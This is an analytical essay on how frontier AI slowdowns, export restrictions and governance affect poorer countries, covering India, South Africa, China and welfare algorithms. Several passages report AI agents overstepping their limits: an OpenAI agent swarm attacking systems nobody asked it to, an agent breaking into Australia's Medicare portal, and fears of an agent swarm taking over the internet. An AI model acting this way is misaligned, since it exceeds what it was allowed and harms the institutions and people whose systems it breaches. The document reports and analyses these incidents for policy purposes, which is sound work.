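The argument from weak recourse is strongest when the state imposes a decision, such as stopping a pension or naming someone as a suspect. The person cannot refuse the system or go elsewhere, so getting the decision corrected is their only protection. The argument is weaker for a farming app or an AI tutor, because a user who notices bad results can stop using it. But being able to stop does not protect the user when the harm is hard to notice or comes all at once, as with a ruined harvest.

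Lending falls somewhere in between. A borrower whom an algorithm rejects can in theory try another lender, but that doesn't help if her village has only one or if all the lenders buy the same credit score.

It also matters whether the system grants benefits or takes them away. Telangana could use the same databases to find poor widows who have no ration card and offer them one. A false match would then lead the state to give some rice to an ineligible family, which is much less serious than leaving an eligible family without it.

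This distinction raises a problem for the World Bank's advice that governments should favour predictive AI in the back office over generative AI at the front line. Samagra Vedika is roughly the kind of back-office system the Bank prefers. These systems are easier for governments to run, but the Bank's own economists warn that their failures can affect large parts of the population. If a chatbot wrongly told Bee she did not qualify for a ration, she could still ask someone else and apply.

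## Slowing frontier AI, and who bears the risk and the delay

Telangana's government chose the software that caused Bismillah Bee to lose her ration, and an Indian court could order that government to check its work. Few poorer countries have comparable control over frontier AI. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, decide how fast to build the models. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said the industry was moving too fast.

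### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could be used to slow frontier development if risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

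Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had become good enough at helping build its successors that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

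Amodei proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

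On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

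Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the pause adds little safety, but it can hardly harm poorer countries much either.

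Delaying a model's training affects poorer countries differently from delaying its release. When a company trains a model later, everyone gets it later, including the company. When it trains the model on time but withholds it from the public, its own staff and chosen partners get further ahead of everyone else.

### India, South Africa and China

Sources in India's IT ministry said in September that India had no reason to stop its AI research because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India mainly wanted applications and models that work for its own people.

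The description is accurate. By July the Indian government had allocated 9.3 million hours of AI chip time to its national AI programme, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026). Meta used about 31 million hours to train a single model released in 2024. A pause in Indian research would therefore barely reduce the dangers Amodei describes.

But India uses frontier models even though it does not build them, and its government has become more worried. By late October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw was saying the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper by early November. The ministry had still not published it in December, citing developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments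 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is consistent with the ministry's refusal to pause, since a country can regulate how people use AI without slowing its own researchers.

Many Indian firms have not yet adopted existing AI. Only 3.5% paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States (Basu, 2026, *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*). Srikanth Velamakanni, head of the Indian technology industry association Nasscom, said that even if innovation stopped immediately, companies would still have five to ten years of work putting existing AI into practice (Business Today, 2026, *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway*). If he is right, slowing frontier AI development in California would do Indian companies little harm for some time.

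South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, was more cautious. At a September BRICS summit in New Delhi, he asked the group of large emerging economies to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). He expected AI to help with poverty, medicine and farming, but said leaders should listen to what its developers were saying about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

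China has called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic also wants Washington to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. It is also a serious obstacle, because a slowdown in America alone could put Chinese companies ahead if it lasted longer than the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

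### Risk that crosses borders

A company racing a rival has little reason to count the risk it imposes on others, and a government that cares only about its own citizens will underrate that risk too. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If a disaster would harm every country equally, an American government that counted only Americans would ignore about 96% of the expected harm.

Small versions of this have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that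 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

Australia is rich and has a professional cybersecurity agency, yet it went three months without knowing. It can also threaten OpenAI with new laws, and is now doing so. A health ministry with only a few IT staff would probably have noticed less and had less influence afterwards, and it might never have found out if the company had said nothing.

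People using AI agents to attack computers have done more damage than agents acting on their own. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold. Investigators suspect AI was used in many of the cases, but the number of reports doesn't show how many.

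Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. That is much more reassuring for a British bank than for an institution without such practice.

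In 2016, hackers ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and got away with $81 million. A Bangladeshi investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had used second-hand network switches that cost $10. The theft took a skilled team many months. If AI agents make such work cheap, criminals can afford to attack district hospitals and provincial tax offices that were never worth a skilled hacker's time.

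Slowing frontier AI would not have prevented this autumn's attacks, many of which used cheap open models that anyone can already download. It would give defenders more time to prepare for the next generation of models. How much a poorer country benefits from that time depends on whether anyone uses it to repair the country's systems.

Poorer countries can also create risks for others. The money stolen from Bangladesh went through a bank in Manila and into casinos, which Philippine law then exempted from checks on money laundering. The exemption helped thieves rob a country poorer than the Philippines. Bangladesh soon recovered about $15 million, and the Philippines ended the exemption in 2017.

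A government could do something similar with AI by inviting developers to run models without the safeguards that other countries require. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's people expects such a project to save 1,000 lives at home and cause 20,000 deaths spread evenly across the world's population. Only 200 of those deaths would be among its own people, so the country would have a net gain of 800 lives, while the world as a whole would have a net loss of 19,000. The country's poverty may justify accepting more risk for its own people in return for its own gain, but it does not justify imposing the other 19,800 deaths on foreigners.

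This is mostly a future danger. Poorer countries other than China train few models near the frontier, so for now they mostly bear risks from other countries' frontier AI rather than create them.

### How much a slowdown would cost the poor

Most of the gains that the World Bank describes for poorer countries come from existing models and small AI, which would stay in use if frontier training slowed. In the Kenyan clinics, officers ignored some good advice, and a better model would have done little to change that.

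Existing AI abilities also keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

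However, today's cheap models build on earlier frontier models. Developers often train a small model on a large one's answers, so delaying a frontier model may also delay the cheaper models based on it. A slowdown could also hold back the work that lowers prices. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which a new model could do a useful task for a clinic for $5 per use, but the clinic can pay only 5 cents.

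| What happens | Months until the clinic can afford it |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, and prices fall 13-fold a year | 22 |
| The model arrives six weeks late | 23 |
| The model arrives a year late | 34 |
| The model arrives on time, but prices fall only 5-fold a year | 34 |
| The model arrives a year late, and prices fall only 5-fold a year | 46 |

A six-week delay makes almost no difference to the clinic, but a year's delay matters, and so does anything that slows the fall in prices. Poorer countries therefore have a strong interest in exempting work on small and efficient models from any slowdown. If engineers who would have built larger models worked on cheaper ones instead, the clinic might not lose anything.

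Medical research is a better reason for poorer countries to fear delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria and tuberculosis kill people mainly in poorer countries. If frontier models would speed up the development of a better vaccine for either disease, a slowdown would lead to more deaths there.

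Those lives also depend on how soon medicines reach poorer countries after discovery. Low-income countries wait about 5.3 years longer than high-income countries for new essential medicines, and closing that gap would save 46 times as much time as avoiding Anthropic's six-week delay. The two delays add up, so the long wait for medicines does not excuse a slowdown that leads to deaths. But a government worried about late cures could gain far more from speeding up drug approval and purchasing than from opposing Anthropic's delay.

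A slowdown is worth the lives lost to delay if it lowers the chance of a disaster enough. The next table shows how large that reduction would have to be for a one-year slowdown to save as many lives as it loses among the 6.8 billion people in poorer countries.

| Deaths in poorer countries because of a one-year slowdown | Needed reduction if the disaster would kill everyone | Needed reduction if it would kill 1% of people |
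|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (1% of a year's deaths from treatable conditions) | 0.001 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
| 8 million (all of a year's deaths from treatable conditions) | 0.12 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| 50 million (a year's deaths from all causes) | 0.7 percentage points | 74 percentage points |

The last row is for someone who thinks AI will soon end nearly all death from disease and old age, so that each year of delay means another year of those deaths. For that person, a fairly small cut in the risk of extinction would still justify waiting a year, but a cut in the risk of a disaster that kills one person in a hundred would not.

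The result depends mainly on how dangerous AI is and how much a year's slowdown would help, and experts disagree widely about both. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. If he had meant that everyone would die, and a year's slowdown removed a twentieth of the risk, the risk would fall by 1.25 percentage points, enough for every row in the middle column. If the risk of extinction were 0.1%, the same proportional cut would lower it by 0.005 points, enough only for the first row.

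Rich countries have fewer deaths per person from treatable conditions. If slowing AI would let such deaths continue for longer, a rich country needs a smaller reduction in extinction risk to offset the lives lost. To that extent, Indermit Gill is right that waiting harms poorer countries more. Similarly, in Jones's model, people would accept much more extinction risk from an AI that also cut ordinary death rates. But Gill also advised leaving worries about extinction to richer countries, and the table doesn't support that, because extinction would also kill the 6.8 billion people it covers.

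### Access to the strongest models

A poorer country can also lose access to a model that already exists. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the news agency ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, went to Washington that month and said India could not build public services on technology subject to "abrupt cutoffs". American officials told him access would not be an issue for trusted partners.

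India is a large market, and the United States wants it as an ally. Malawi or Bolivia would have much less to bargain with, and Washington can withdraw "trusted partner" status. Even rich allies could lose access. Business Standard reported that in September Donald Trump told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a British agency.

Companies also restrict their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This is reasonable because a model that can find the weak points in a hospital's network is useful to both the hospital and a thief.

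The restriction partly protects poorer countries. When an approved company uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw in a widely used operating system, a clinic in Lilongwe is protected too if someone there installs the fix. But nobody abroad is likely to check software that a government commissioned for itself, such as a land registry or a tax system. The officials who run it would need the model, or help from someone who has it. If they get neither while criminals use open models with the safeguards removed, the restriction leaves them worse defended than a rich country's officials.

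Developers could reduce this problem by reserving places for the computer emergency teams that many poorer countries already have. Checking applicants takes work, and a government might use such a model against journalists or neighbouring states. The risk of misuse is a reason to supervise the model's use closely, perhaps by letting a trusted outside team run it on the government's systems, but it does not justify leaving hospitals undefended.

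Once a ministry has downloaded an open model, nobody can cut off its access. If a slowdown led to a ban on releasing open models, poorer countries would lose their best protection against American export rules. But a ban might be the only way to keep some dangerous abilities from criminals. Governments could limit the loss by restricting only models that tests show to be above a set level of danger, so that the smaller models most clinics and schools use would stay available.

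### Whether safety and development compete

Joanna Wiaterek and Jared Perlo call the choice between safety and development a false one for poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues reach a similar view by asking how countries with weak institutions and many low-paid workers would fare if AI matched or surpassed people at most economically valuable work.

They describe six dangers, several of which are failures of development. Companies that now send call-centre and factory work abroad, where wages are lower, might bring it home and automate it. AI could also make armed conflict deadlier, help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate people, and further marginalize smaller cultures. The sixth danger is that nobody can yet guarantee that the most advanced models will act on good values, which could lead to catastrophe.

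Their argument about jobs is important because the World Bank's low estimate of automation in poorer countries covers only what AI could do to the tasks in existing jobs. A garment worker might be safe by this measure and still lose her job when a foreign buyer moves production to an automated factory in its own country.

Abungu and colleagues also use Myanmar as a warning about fast adoption. The share of its people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The internet gave them information and new ways to earn a living, but social media also spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Stronger safeguards on the platforms might have prevented some of this harm without keeping anyone offline, which supports the claim that safety and development can go together.

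The best reply is that work on frontier safety and work on local safety still compete for money and people. A ministry with five officials who understand AI can send one of them to talks on frontier safety or have her check the software in its clinics. The clinic work will certainly have some effect, but one small country's delegate will hardly change what AI companies in California do. And if a slowdown does delay a vaccine, the wait will harm some people, however carefully the companies design the slowdown.

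This reply shows that the choice is sometimes real, but not that countries are justified in ignoring frontier risk. Countries can share the cost by letting a regional body such as the African Union speak for many of them. Some protections serve both aims. A hospital that keeps backups and updates its software is safer from AI-assisted criminals and loses fewer patient records in an ordinary power cut.

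Some of the six dangers are also better reasons for a slowdown than others. More time would help researchers make models reliable. But it would only postpone the loss of factory jobs, unless governments used the time to prepare workers and find other exports. Authoritarian governments can do a great deal of surveillance with current models, so delaying the next ones would do little to protect their citizens from it.

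### Who takes part in the decisions

Most poorer countries have had no part in setting rules for frontier AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them. Only seven countries, all rich, were party to all of them.

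Amodei's plan would do little to change this. Its second step involves frontier AI companies in democratic countries, and hardly any poorer democracy has such a company. Its third step is mainly about agreement with China. Kenya and Brazil would have to accept whatever pace the others chose.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, compared with 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley. But the New Delhi declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. As host, India promoted wider use of AI, so giving poorer countries more influence would not necessarily produce more caution.

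The UN has gone further in including every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 and lost by a wide margin. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a government or a company. The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, so it is weaker than the independent evaluation Ramaphosa asked for. It does give small countries advice that does not come from the companies.

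Taking part in talks matters less if the important decisions happen elsewhere. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't help a third country whose records an AI agent has broken into. Requiring companies to tell any affected government within days would place little burden on them. It would help even a state with few experts, which could at least disconnect the system and warn the people whose records were exposed. Poorer countries could push for this requirement at the UN without taking a position on how fast Anthropic should train its next model.
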